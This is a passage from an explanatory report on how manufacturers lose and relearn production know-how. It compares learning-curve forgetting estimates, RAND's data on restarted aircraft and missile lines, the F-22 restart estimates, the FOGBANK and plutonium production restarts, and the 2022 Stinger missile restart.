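David and Brachet estimated that ambulance companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next. That is a loss of roughly 11 percent a month, and it leaves about 24 percent after a year. The companies kept 77 percent per quarter of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37 percent of the experience of those who had left. David and Brachet attributed about 62 percent of the forgetting to turnover and 38 percent to fading skill.

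They also showed why the usual correction for turnover may fail. Earlier researchers, including Thompson, could only add hiring and departure rates to their models. A departure rate counts veterans and beginners equally, although a company loses far more know-how when a veteran leaves. In the Mississippi data, adding these rates did not change the estimates of forgetting.

Paramedics have a nearly flat learning curve. A 50 percent increase in experience saved about 40 seconds per call, or 2 percent. On Benkard's curve for the L-1011, the same increase would cut labour per aircraft by 23 percent. An ambulance company can therefore forget faster than an aircraft plant and still lose much less productivity.

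Individual skills also fade at different speeds. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) reports from earlier psychological research that people forget very little about how to do tasks they control continuously, such as riding a bicycle, but may forget much of how to do procedural tasks, such as operating a computer. This complicates the link between forgetting and tacit knowledge, because cycling is a tacit skill that people retain. A retired worker may keep a feel for the tools for decades but forget the sequence of steps, which a good written procedure can restore.

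The table compares the studies that estimate a rate of forgetting. The Liberty ship figures are Hidalgo's, and the last column assumes no production during the year.

| Study | Producer | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty shipyards | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson | Liberty shipyards, with data from the archives | 3–6%, though Thompson allows for zero | 48–69%, or all of it |
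| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 | 4–5% | 55–61% |
| David and Brachet | Mississippi ambulance companies | about 11% | 24% |

Part of the spread is probably real, because workers left some of these employers faster than others and the tasks were so different. The rest comes from differences in what each researcher could observe. A yard that switches to another type of ship, or a factory short of parts, will use more hours for a while, and in a model that contains only output and labour, those extra hours show up as forgetting. Better data have mostly lowered the estimates for manufacturing. A loss of about 5 percent a month is a reasonable upper figure for a plant that stays open, and 20 percent looks too high.

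### Competition between firms that forget

Forgetting also changes how rival producers behave. In *Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (2010), Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues built a general model of competition between firms that both learn and forget. Unlike a model with learning alone, it can produce aggressive price-cutting, market dominance by one firm, and multiple equilibria, meaning that the same costs and demand are compatible with more than one stable pattern of competition.

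Forgetting can help one firm dominate a market, even though it also reduces the leader's advantage. When producers forget, a firm that loses an order misses a chance to learn and also loses some of the know-how it already had. A low price can keep the seller in practice while its rival gets out of practice. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about any particular industry. If real markets work this way, a manufacturer could lose much of its know-how while its line was still open, because a competitor kept winning the orders.

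### Why long closures are different

Most of these producers kept running or paused only briefly. Lockheed was still building L-1011s in its worst year, and the ambulance companies operated throughout. Applying their monthly rates to a factory that has been shut for a year or more is guesswork, because the rate of loss may not be constant. When a line closes for good, the managers leave along with everyone else, so the loss in the first month could be far more than 5 percent. Later losses might be slower, since people who have moved to other jobs nearby still remember a good deal.

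The formula also gives strange results over long periods. If a plant on an 80 percent curve has experience equal to 100 units, its first unit took about 4.4 times as much labour as its latest. After a ten-year halt with a loss of 5 percent a month, the formula predicts that the next unit would take about seven times as much labour as the last one before the halt, so the plant would be worse at the job than when it first started. That is conceivable if the original designers have gone, but nothing in the data supports it.

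In this model, production after a halt of any length takes a finite number of labour hours, so forgetting can make production more expensive but never impossible. Benkard's full description of aircraft production also limits output by whichever of labour and materials runs short, but the equation he estimated covers only labour. His hours also exclude work on the wings, doors and tail, which subcontractors made, so they would not show that a supplier had forgotten how to make a wing.

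Selection is a further problem, because a plant that tries to restart and never produces an acceptable unit has no figure for hours per unit and cannot be included in this kind of study. Benkard also cautions that forgetting may not matter in every industry where firms learn. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all labour-intensive industries with fairly high staff turnover. In chemical processing, much of the learning consists of engineers adjusting the process, and nobody had measured how long that learning lasts after a plant shuts down. Estimates for long halts need data from production lines that companies closed and later reopened, such as those in RAND's restart data.

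## Comparisons of restarted aircraft and missile lines

Birkler and three RAND colleagues collected data on restarted aircraft and missile lines in the early 1990s, when the US Department of Defense expected to close many production lines and wanted to know whether it could reopen them later. Restarted lines had usually cost less than the original programmes and delivered somewhat sooner. But they had lost much of their efficiency, with the first unit after a restart typically taking far more labour than the last one before the closure.

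Seven of the programmes had stopped and restarted. They were the C-5 military transport, the B-1 bomber, the U-2R spy plane, the OV-10 light military aircraft, the Jetstar business jet, a naval helicopter built by Kaman, and the AGM-65 air-to-ground missile. Manufacturers had prepared restart proposals for three others, the S-3 anti-submarine aircraft, the F-117 stealth aircraft and the CH-46 helicopter. Boeing also described the work of closing its 707 airliner line. The manufacturers considered their cost figures confidential, so RAND published mainly percentages and ratios.

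The team measured three intervals for each programme: from the start of development to the first production delivery, from the restart contract to the first delivery after the restart, and from the last original delivery to the first restarted one (the production gap). Comparing the first two shows roughly how much time a restart saves.

### Time and one-time costs

Restarting production of a major aircraft took about three years on average from contract to first delivery. That was only about a year less than the original programmes took, or one to two years less according to Birkler's summary. Three years is also the usual wait for the slowest parts, so suppliers' backlogs may have determined the schedule more than retraining workers did.

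A restart saves more time after the first delivery. The armed forces already have mechanics, spare parts and manuals for the aircraft, and if the design has not changed much, they can use the first one immediately, without the test programme that a new type needs.

Nonrecurring cost is the cost of work done once to set up production, such as tooling and qualification. Only the C-5 and the S-3 had separate figures for it. The table shows the nonrecurring labour for each restart as a percentage of that in the original programme. LTV was a subcontractor that built about half of the S-3's structure.

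| One-time labour | C-5, Lockheed | S-3, Lockheed | S-3, LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Tooling | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| Quality assurance | 16% | 11% | 110% |
| Total | 11% | 10% | 5% |

LTV's 110 percent for quality assurance is less alarming than it looks because the hours were very few both times. RAND used the totals to reach its general-sounding result that a restart needs about 10 percent of the original one-time labour.

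The evidence for that result is limited. The S-3 restart was only a proposal, and a company that wants an order has reason to keep its estimate low. The two cases are also not independent, because Lockheed had already restarted the C-5 and, in Birkler's view, undoubtedly drew on that experience when it prepared the S-3 proposal. Both manufacturers had kept making spare parts for the existing fleet and maintaining it, so they retained some of the people, suppliers and records that a fully closed programme would have had to replace.

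Lockheed already had a separate contract to develop the improved S-3B, so much of the engineering for the new model did not count as a restart cost. The 10 percent figure is probably far too low for a restart budget that must also cover significant design improvements, and it may be slightly high if the design is unchanged.

### Labour on the restarted aircraft

For the work repeated on every aircraft, the team fitted one learning curve to the original production run and another to the restart. The table compares the averages. A higher slope percentage means slower improvement.

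| Recurring labour | Comparisons | First restarted unit as share of original first unit (range) | Original slope | Restart slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 3 | 29% (6–53%) | 61% | 79% |
| Tooling | 3 | 40% (18–55%) | 69% | 74% |
| Production | 10 | 52% (29–82%) | 80% | 88% |
| Quality assurance | 4 | 52% (35–74%) | 76% | 84% |

In Birkler's summary, engineering is about 20 percent of the original, but the three cases in the detailed figures average 29 percent. Those three cases and the three for tooling all come from the C-5 and the S-3, and have the same weaknesses as the one-time costs. The production figures are more reliable because they cover seven programmes and most of the comparisons involve actual restarts.

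Adding the cases that combined one-time and recurring labour brought the total to 37 pairs of curves. In every pair, the restart began with less labour than the original programme and then improved more slowly. Another ten cases had only a single restart figure. Nine of these figures were below the original curve, and the tenth was on it.

The B-1 was the exception, and RAND left it out of these counts because the original B-1A had never reached full production. The first B-1B needed about three times as much tooling labour as the first B-1A, even though Rockwell had stored the old tooling. A company that has built only a few aircraft may not yet have most of the tools for regular production, so it would still have to pay for them when it restarted.

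Suppose a factory with average figures had built 100 aircraft before it closed. On an 80 percent curve, the hundredth would have taken about 23 percent as much production labour as the first. If the first restarted aircraft took 52 percent as much, it would need more than twice the labour of the hundredth, and about the same as the eighth. Similarly, in 16 of RAND's 20 comparisons of recurring labour, production restarted at a level that the original programme had reached by its tenth unit or earlier.

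The advantage also shrinks as production continues. With the average production figures, the restart curve would meet the original one at about the 116th aircraft, after which each restarted aircraft would take more labour than its original counterpart. A few pairs of curves did cross, although Birkler thought a contractor would be unlikely to let the restart stay above the original for long. The team also calculated that building the whole original quantity again on the restart curve would take 48 to 70 percent of the original labour for recurring engineering and 70 to 110 percent for quality assurance.

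The companies attributed the lower starting point mainly to having fewer of the problems common in new programmes. New programmes almost always had late or incomplete data, which led to errors in the drawings and tools and then to parts that were hard to make or did not fit together. Restarts had fewer of these problems because the first programme had already dealt with them. Much of the saving may therefore have come from corrected drawings and working tools, which remain when workers leave. A restarted line could begin well below its original labour cost even if its workers had forgotten a great deal.

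### The length of the gap

In RAND's regressions, the only useful predictors of recurring labour for the first restarted unit were the labour for the original first unit and the slope of the original learning curve. The regressions did not show that a longer production gap increased this labour, as it should if a plant loses a fixed share of its experience each month.

Gap length did matter once the team included one-time labour. In the equation that used all 37 cases, the first unit after a ten-year gap was about 2.3 times as expensive as it would have been with no gap. But that equation was typically off by nearly a factor of two, and the cases that included one-time labour came from only three programmes, two of them proposed restarts. With so few programmes, the team could also easily have missed a real effect of gap length on recurring labour.

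Contractors at RAND's 1992 workshop agreed that an idle line loses nearly everything it is going to lose in the first year or two, so a five-year gap would be little worse than a two-year one. Lockheed had found that a line kept some of its learning even after ten years, provided that the approach to tooling stayed the same. This conflicts with the usual formula for forgetting, under which a plant can be worse after ten years than when it first started.

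Even a short closure can be costly. Birkler reports that the US Army bought 838 AH-1G helicopters without interruption, then 244 more after a 13-month break. The later helicopters cost an average of 23.9 percent more than they would have if production had continued along the old cost curve. Because this is an average over all 244, the extra cost must have lasted well beyond the first few aircraft.

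### Where the results may not apply

Birkler cautioned that the data covered few types of weapon and very few restarts, and that the companies had done little at shutdown to make a restart easier. Birkler also lacked data on restarts without the original developer and producer. Anecdotes suggested that such a restart would be possible, but its time, cost and risk were speculative.

The third caveat, that a restart might be less practical once an industry's skilled workers had scattered, is the most relevant to the loss of know-how. Aircraft companies built other types during the gap, so their employees kept practising related skills and their methods kept improving. Birkler added that in a declining industry, starting a new programme might be even harder than restarting an old one, so a restart could still be the better choice, though much more expensive than before.

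The figures also leave out most of what suppliers do. RAND had little data on materials and purchased parts, and compared only labour. It justified this by estimating that materials made up about 20 percent of the recurring cost of 100 new fighters, but that estimate excluded engines and avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems). For the main contractor, purchased items could account for 60 to 80 percent of a modern weapon. A company might therefore recover its own assembly skills as quickly as RAND's results suggest and still have no supplier for an engine or a radar.

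Munitions plants listed the problems they had with restarts but gave no comparable cost data. They stopped and restarted lines fairly often, and even simple ammunition typically took at least 18 months to return to production. Besides the lost workers and undocumented changes already reported, plants had trouble finding qualified suppliers of materials. Newer computer-controlled machines needed programming, and staff had to be trained to use them. Many ammunition items required X-ray inspection of every unit before the process could qualify again. Plants also became better at finding and correcting faults the longer a line ran, so even a short stop was inefficient.

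RAND treated ships separately because the main limits on building them are the shipyard and its trained staff. If both are available, a navy can often reorder an earlier design without reopening a dedicated line.

### What to keep, and who pays for it

Birkler assumed that nobody who had worked on the old line would be available for the new one, and so advised companies to leave records and tools in a state that strangers could use years later. Of the 26 items the workshop considered essential, only three were expensive to store: the fabrication and assembly tools, the master gauges, and any machine tools unique to the product. The rest were mostly paper and data, including software source code and detailed build plans.

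Buying records deserved particular attention because so much of a modern weapon comes from suppliers. Birkler recommended that the company and its critical suppliers review every purchased item, from raw material to complex equipment, and judge whether anyone would still make it later. The government could then support a weak supplier or plan for a substitute. This planning had to begin no later than the last production order.

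To preserve knowledge of the work itself, Birkler suggested that the company film fabrication and assembly and interview key technical and shop staff. If production was likely to restart, a team of 10 to 15 people could keep the drawings up to date as the armed forces modified the weapon. Birkler also suggested making the manufacturer responsible for overhauls, which would keep its engineers and production workers in practice. Several of the restarted programmes would clearly have needed more time and money without such an arrangement. Overhaul work probably preserves more tacit knowledge than filming, because people keep handling the product and can teach newcomers.

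Contractors have little reason to pay to preserve a closed production line, because they have no contract to charge for the work and most closed lines never reopen. Some even had an incentive to make a restart impossible, because the old product might compete with their next programme. Birkler therefore wanted the government to pay for preservation as part of the last production contract. Preservation could cost less than disposing of the tools under the normal rules, and only 35 of the 115 weapon systems in a trial screening seemed worth considering for a restart.

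In a later study of the C-17 transport, RAND concluded that keeping the tools would make a restart cheaper but might not be worth the investment if a restart was unlikely. There is also little direct evidence of how much careful preservation saves. The 1993 data cannot show this, because the companies had taken so few preservation steps before those restarts. Rockwell's estimate for the B-1 covers only tooling, which is one part of the advice.

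Keeping a line running at a low rate preserves more than closing it, but can soon cost more. Birkler used the M-1 tank as an example. Returning its closed factories to high-rate production would have cost roughly $1 billion. The lowest practical rate was about ten tanks a month at $5 million each, so 20 months of unneeded tanks would have cost the same. Rough calculations for other weapons put the break-even point at one to two years, provided the owner had preserved the closed plant properly.

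### The F-22 estimates

The US Air Force had a chance to apply this advice with the F-22, a stealth fighter built mainly by Lockheed Martin. The Department of Defense decided in 2009 to end production at 187 aircraft. Younossi, Brancato and colleagues (2010) warned in *Ending F-22A Production* that closing the line without preserving its main elements would make a restart expensive and difficult.

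RAND compared three ways of buying 75 more aircraft. It estimated the total cost at $13 billion if production continued at full rate, $16 billion if the line stayed warm by making five a year for three years, and $17 billion if it closed for two years and restarted. Unlike in the tank example, keeping the line warm was slightly cheaper than restarting it, even after a gap of only two years. The manufacturers expected about 20 percent of their subcontractors to have at least an even chance of problems that could make them unavailable after the gap. Few were likely to go out of business, and the main worries were about skilled workers, security clearances and facilities.

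Congress then asked for a plan to preserve the tooling. In 2011 RAND estimated that keeping all the government-owned tools, instead of only those needed to maintain the fleet, would cost an extra $17 million and then about $150,000 a year. The extra tools had cost $194 million. Restarting production in 2013 would require about $307 million in one-time spending. The 75 aircraft would then cost an average of $233 million each, compared with $183 million if production had never stopped.

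The Air Force's later estimate was far higher. It sent Congress a study in June 2017 of what it would take to build another 194 aircraft, and, as the Washington Examiner reported, had no plans to go ahead. The War Zone (2018), a defence news site, obtained the study through a freedom of information request. The one-time costs, in 2016 dollars, came to almost $9.9 billion:

| One-time cost | Amount | Share |
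|---|---|---|
| Refurbishing the tooling | $228 million | 2% |
| Requalifying sources of parts and raw materials | $1,218 million | 12% |
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5,768 million | 58% |
| Other restart costs | $1,156 million | 12% |
| Additional government costs | $1,498 million | 15% |
| Total | $9,869 million | 100% |

The Air Force still had about 95 percent of the F-22's production tooling, so preservation had largely worked, but tooling made up only 2 percent of the cost. The factories had gone or were busy with other aircraft, including the F-35, and nobody was making the F-22's radar or engine any more. Redesigning subsystems and requalifying suppliers accounted for about 70 percent of the one-time cost, and RAND's 1993 labour figures mostly did not cover this work.

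The two F-22 estimates differ so much partly because they cover different restarts. RAND assumed the Air Force would reorder the existing model after a gap of a few years, while many electronics suppliers were still active. The later estimate included new subsystems and a larger order. But even without the redesign and the additional government costs, it came to about $2.6 billion, more than eight times RAND's figure before adjusting for inflation.

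The War Zone puts the F-22's original development and other one-time costs at roughly $30 billion. By that estimate, the restart would have cost about a third as much as the original one-time work, or about 14 percent without the redesign. The 14 percent figure is close to RAND's 10 percent for the C-5 and S-3. The comparison is loose because RAND counted labour hours and the F-22 figures are in dollars from different years, but it suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from the need to replace obsolete subsystems.

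There are good reasons to doubt the Air Force's total. The study cost only about $37,000 and relied heavily on RAND's 2011 work. One of the four subsystems was an unspecified placeholder, in case officials later found something else to replace. The Air Force worried that new F-22s would take money from the F-35, and it did not consider whether the F-35's parts and suppliers could reduce the cost. The War Zone thought officials had probably settled on their conclusion before the study began.

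The site also questioned why the price would fall only from $216 million for the first aircraft to $206 million for the last, a drop of 5 percent over 194 aircraft. Restarted lines improve slowly, but on RAND's average restart curve for production labour, the last aircraft would still take about 62 percent less labour than the first. Purchased parts would reduce the effect of this saving on the total price, though perhaps not enough to explain such a small drop.

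Restarting F-22 production would also have taken much longer than the aircraft restarts RAND studied in 1993, which averaged about three years. According to the Air Force report, as quoted in The National Interest's *A New Report Reveals Why There Won't Be Any 'New' F-22 Raptors*, deliveries would have begun in the mid-to-late 2020s, roughly eight years or more after a 2017 order.

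## Case reports from nuclear weapons materials

The Air Force never restarted F-22 production, so the problems its study described remain forecasts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear warheads, had to restart production of a material the country had stopped making about a decade earlier. In March 2007, seven years into the programme that needed the material, NNSA found that it could not make a usable batch.

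The material is code-named FOGBANK. Its composition, manufacture and function are secret, but the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that arms experts generally believe it is an aerogel, a stiff but extremely light solid. The fullest public account of the restart is GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an unclassified summary of a secret audit. It covers money, dates and management in detail but omits the chemistry.

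### Making FOGBANK again

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made FOGBANK in the 1980s. The government decided in the early 1990s to end production and later dismantled the production facility. Only a pilot plant survived, with a few machines for making test quantities. Nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76, a Navy warhead for submarine-launched Trident II missiles.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. It began renewing the ageing parts of its existing warheads instead of replacing the warheads with new designs. The W76 programme started in 2000 and was meant to add 20 to 30 years to the warhead's life. Since nobody could explode a refurbished warhead to check it, the Navy strongly preferred FOGBANK, which had worked in past tests, to any substitute. Los Alamos could not yet simulate a substitute well enough to show that it would behave the same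 way.

NNSA knew from the start that FOGBANK was one of the programme's greatest risks. According to GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. It planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, and to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime. It would also consider developing an alternative material that was easier to make.

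NNSA thought it would need two years of trial production, so it set March 2005 as the new plant's opening date and worked backwards to a construction schedule with no time to spare. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated the time needed to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter nuclear safety rules, which required equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The manager of the W76 programme needed the plant but had no authority over its construction. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process.

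The pilot plant ran from 2000 until 2003, when NNSA moved the plant's funding to other warheads. After work resumed in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected product quality, but they did fewer experiments than planned. NNSA had dropped the alternative material at the outset, partly because it had made FOGBANK before and was confident it could do so again. Yet in a review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had concluded that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

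When the final batches turned out to be faulty in March 2007, NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made FOGBANK a priority for its laboratories and factories. It also returned to the alternative material, which Los Alamos could now model with more confidence. Even so, it missed the original date of September 2007 for completing the first refurbished warhead. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA had been making FOGBANK successfully since spring 2008. It finished the first warhead in September 2008, a year late.

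While the Navy waited for refurbished warheads, it had to replace ageing parts in its old ones. NNSA planned to catch up by refurbishing more warheads each year, which left less room for further problems. Press reports in May 2009 that the Navy still had no refurbished warheads made the FOGBANK delay look longer than it was. Lewis (2009) pointed out in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* that the later delay came from a different part, the system that arms and fires the warhead.

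### What the delay cost

GAO puts the cost of the FOGBANK problems at $69 million, about 2 percent of the W76 programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. Fixing production cost $22 million, and developing the alternative material cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008. Some of that money kept its technicians in practice, so the loss of know-how at one plant led the government to pay to preserve skills at another.

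Some accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently because they count the cost of the alternative material twice. The Washington Examiner describes $23 million for the alternative and then "an additional $69 million", but GAO's $69 million already includes the $23 million.

Neither total includes the cost of the new plant. Godsberg, in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, puts that cost at $50 million, citing a Knoxville newspaper, and notes that the Washington Post gave $23 million. The Post probably confused the plant with the alternative material, since it also described a "new Fogbank" that was still awaiting certification. If the Knoxville figure is right, building the plant and fixing production together cost about $72 million, excluding any spending on the pilot plant.

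The $69 million is also only an overrun. It excludes the two years of trial production that NNSA had planned from the beginning because it knew it would have to relearn the process, so the figure is a poor measure of the full cost of closing the original line.

### The missing impurity

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained the technical fault. The new team's failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted decades earlier. Investigators eventually traced them to the modern purification process, which removed too much of an impurity. The old process had left some behind, subtly changing the material's structure in a way that a later production step depended on.

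The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had never documented or deliberately controlled it. Collins's laser builders had similarly not known that a short lead mattered. Once the new team understood the impurity's role, they worked out how much the product needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored it.

Ordinary quality checks could easily miss a fault like this. Manufacturers usually set a maximum for impurities, and by that standard the purer modern ingredient would have looked like an improvement on the old one.

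A complete record of what the original makers believed about FOGBANK would not have been enough to make it again. An accurate manual would have told the new team to purify the ingredient, which they did better than their predecessors. Filming the old line or interviewing its staff before the shutdown would have had the same limitation. Former workers might still have helped during the restart, because they could have recognised the failures and remembered what they changed when they had the same problem.

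Stored samples of the old ingredients, old laboratory analyses and a detailed log of failed batches would have been more useful than a fuller manual. Chemists could have compared the old ingredients with the new ones using the samples, or using the analyses if those included impurities that seemed unimportant at the time. The log could have given the investigators an earlier clue.

Continuous production might have exposed the problem sooner. If Y-12 had still been making FOGBANK when it changed the purification method, bad batches would have followed the change, giving engineers an obvious cause to investigate. After the long break, the building, equipment and staff were also new, so there were many more possible causes. But the old line was less secure than it looked, because a purer ingredient could have disrupted it at any time.

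Restarting FOGBANK production was somewhat like reinventing it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected after a break in practice, and the second team came to understand the process better than the first. NNSA says the new FOGBANK is at least as good as the original, but outsiders cannot check this because the specifications are secret.

Production has also remained vulnerable to ordinary accidents. In *At Oak Ridge*, Jacobson (2015) reported that a chemical spill in December 2014 had shut the facility that makes FOGBANK and that NNSA could not say when it would reopen.

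### The dispute over the cause

GAO wrote that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make FOGBANK because it had few records and the experts had gone. In August 2009, NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. The agency said it had needed to create a new production capability from scratch and had met the difficulties expected with any complex material. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work.

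The Center, an American arms control group, mainly blamed management. In June 2009, in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public*, it criticised a Los Angeles Times article that presented the delay as a sign of eroding expertise. The Center cited GAO's finding that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by carrying out its plan to limit the risk. By August it said, more cautiously, that poor planning and incompetence had mattered at least as much as any shortage of trained people or modern facilities.

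The dispute was partly about whether the country needed new warheads. Supporters of a proposed new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, used FOGBANK to argue that the government could not keep refurbishing old weapons indefinitely, while opponents wanted to show that it could. GAO thought the same management failures raised doubts about NNSA's ability to produce the new design.

GAO reports that NNSA had recognised that it lacked the knowledge and expertise to manufacture FOGBANK, and NNSA's own laboratory later described the episode as "lost knowledge". NNSA's denial may still be correct in a narrow sense. The agency may have had a reasonable account of what the original makers thought they were doing, and the original makers' early failures suggest that production was always hard to start. Even so, a plant that has a recipe but cannot make a usable product from it has lost the ability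 to produce it.

There is good evidence for blaming the delay on management. GAO noted that the plant opened about a year late and that the warhead was late by almost exactly as long. NNSA also took about a year to get from the faulty batches of March 2007 to successful production. If the plant had opened on time, the fault might have appeared in early 2006, and a similar investigation could have ended before the first warhead was due.

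Better management would not have removed the fault, however, because the new team would still have purified the ingredient too well and then had to find out why the product failed. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes too far in claiming that FOGBANK production only needed more emphasis. NNSA gave it that emphasis under Code Blue and still missed its deadline by a year.

Judging by the public record, the loss of know-how made difficult relearning unavoidable, and poor management turned it into a year's delay. GAO reported both problems, while the journalists and the Center each stressed only one. GAO's explanation for the lost knowledge is incomplete, because better records might have shortened the search but could not have explained the impurity.

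### A plastic for the B61 bomb

In the same years, NNSA avoided restarting production of another material, a plastic in the B61 bomb. It had assumed it could reuse the plastic from the old bombs, and had set its delivery dates before checking. Tests then showed that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA tried to develop a better one, which added $11 million to the programme's cost, but the new material did not keep the necessary shape or perform under all conditions.

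NNSA went back to the original plastic after the military agreed that one of the bomb's 1960s requirements was out of date. NNSA no longer made that plastic either, but it found enough in other B61 bombs it was taking apart. The government had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. NNSA finished on schedule in November 2008, though each bomb cost almost twice as much as planned.

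Surplus products can therefore make a restart unnecessary, as long as the owner needs only a limited quantity and the old parts are still good. Reviewing the requirement earlier would have saved more of the time and money that NNSA spent trying to meet it. GAO says the military should have done this in 2001 or 2002, but it did not formally change the requirement until March 2006.

### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

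A pit is the plutonium core of a thermonuclear weapon's first stage. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits from 1952 to 1989, including most of those still in the American stockpile. Production stopped in 1989 after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations, and the country has not made pits on a large scale since.

Rocky Flats left far better records than the FOGBANK line. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that the plant documented everything, and that hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures survived in a vault in Denver. The Department of Energy (2020) describes a team moving archive material to Los Alamos, which now makes pits, and digitising it. Some experienced people moved too. A Los Alamos National Laboratory profile describes an engineer who spent 18 years at Rocky Flats and later worked as a contractor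 for the laboratory's pit division.

Los Alamos has made pits in small numbers but has had difficulty producing them regularly and in quantity. It produced about 30 for one type of warhead from 2007 into the early 2010s, and in October 2024 NNSA announced the first production pit for another, the W87-1.

Much of that difficulty comes from the buildings. Plutonium work requires a heavily protected facility, and safety rules limit how much plutonium it can hold. *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) lists options that include making PF-4, the Los Alamos plutonium building, more resistant to earthquakes and using less cautious assumptions when calculating the radiation dose from an accident. According to a later study for Congress, trying to raise PF-4's output by adding equipment and a second shift would be "very high risk."

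The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's pit plans, quotes that judgement and has tracked the schedule. In 2019, the year of the study, NNSA expected Los Alamos to finish its preparations and start making 30 pits a year by 2026, at a total cost of $3 billion. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, NNSA said the preparations would finish no earlier than the end of fiscal year 2032, about six years later. The national programme also includes a second factory, in South Carolina. In January 2023 GAO estimated that setting up production at both sites would cost at least $18 billion to $24 billion, and criticised NNSA for lacking a complete cost estimate or schedule.

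Some of the problems GAO later recorded are similar to those behind the FOGBANK delay. In an update to its 2009 audit, GAO reported that NNSA had not acted on its recommendation to set a realistic schedule for the W76. It found the same weakness in several later weapons programmes, including the W87-1. GAO also closed a recommendation to coordinate new factories with the weapons that need them, marking it "not implemented" and citing continuing problems in building facilities for pits, uranium, explosives and other materials. It noted one improvement, an agreement for the plutonium office to report quarterly to the W87-1 programme on pit production.

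The gap of more than 35 years in large-scale production is therefore a poor measure of how long it takes to relearn pit-making. Existing pits last for decades, so the government was under less pressure to restart, and construction and safety requirements explain much of its slow progress since then. Good records and former staff can help Los Alamos make pits, but they cannot add space for handling plutonium.

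### Plutonium-238 for spacecraft

Plutonium-238 is a different isotope from the plutonium used in weapons. It gives off steady heat, which NASA turns into electricity on spacecraft that go too far from the Sun, or to places too dark or dusty, for solar panels. The United States stopped making it in 1988, when a reactor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shut down. The country then used its remaining stock and bought more from Russia until those purchases also ended.

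The Department of Energy began to re-establish plutonium-238 production in the early 2010s with NASA funding. In December 2015, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced that it had made 50 grams, the first U.S. production in nearly 30 years. Some of the new material went into the power supply of the Perseverance rover, which left for Mars in 2020.

The restart had several advantages over the FOGBANK and pit efforts. The department already had suitable research reactors and a store of neptunium, the starting material, so it did not have to build a whole production complex first. NASA also needed only small quantities and could wait while output grew.

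Production has still grown slowly. In 2023 the department sent half a kilogram to Los Alamos, its largest shipment since the restart, and was still aiming to reach a steady 1.5 kilograms a year by 2026. Producing the first sample took about four years, and getting from there to regular output was planned to take more than twice as long. Anyone relying on a restarted line needs to know when it will reach the required rate, which may be many years after it first makes the material.

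## Case reports from missiles and artillery shells since 2022

Missiles and artillery shells are a better guide to ordinary manufacturing than the FOGBANK and plutonium programmes, which worked with secret or dangerous materials for a single government customer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of weapons from its own stocks and tried to replace them quickly. Congress voted extra money within weeks and later relaxed the purchasing rules. Some American production lines had almost stopped by then while others were busy, so the results give some idea of how much it helps to have a line already running.

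Few of these lines had much spare capacity. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* traces this to the end of the Cold War, when American planners stopped preparing for a war against the Soviet Union and started preparing for two short regional wars, which would need far fewer munitions.

### The Stinger restart

By 2022 the United States had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. The Army had full stocks, was extending the life of its old missiles and wanted a more modern replacement. Raytheon was still building a few Stingers for a foreign customer. *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* (Breaking Defense, April 2022) reports that the customer supplied many of the obsolete components from a limited remaining pool. Loidolt reports that the programme had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders.

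Raytheon was assembling Stinger missiles in April 2022, so the line was strictly speaking warm, although Wes Kremer, the company's president, told Defense One that the Stinger had been out of production for 20 years, and Loidolt calls the line cold. But the orders were too small and irregular to preserve much. The makers of the seeker's parts got no business from them, because the customer supplied its own parts, and Raytheon had little reason to train new assemblers.

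The makers of the rocket motors had stayed in practice. L3Harris (2024) reports that its Aerojet Rocketdyne business had produced Stinger motors for decades, for foreign sales and for the Army's life-extension programme. Loidolt nevertheless lists limited motor production among the obstacles to the restart. The makers probably lacked capacity rather than know-how, because several other missile programmes needed more motors at the same time.

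The main parts problem was in the seeker, the unit in the missile's nose that finds the target. In April 2022 Greg Hayes, then chief executive of Raytheon's parent company, said that some components were no longer on sale and that the company would have to redesign the electronics. He expected that in 2023 or 2024 output would reach the level needed to refill the stockpile. In June 2023 the company was still redesigning circuit cards.

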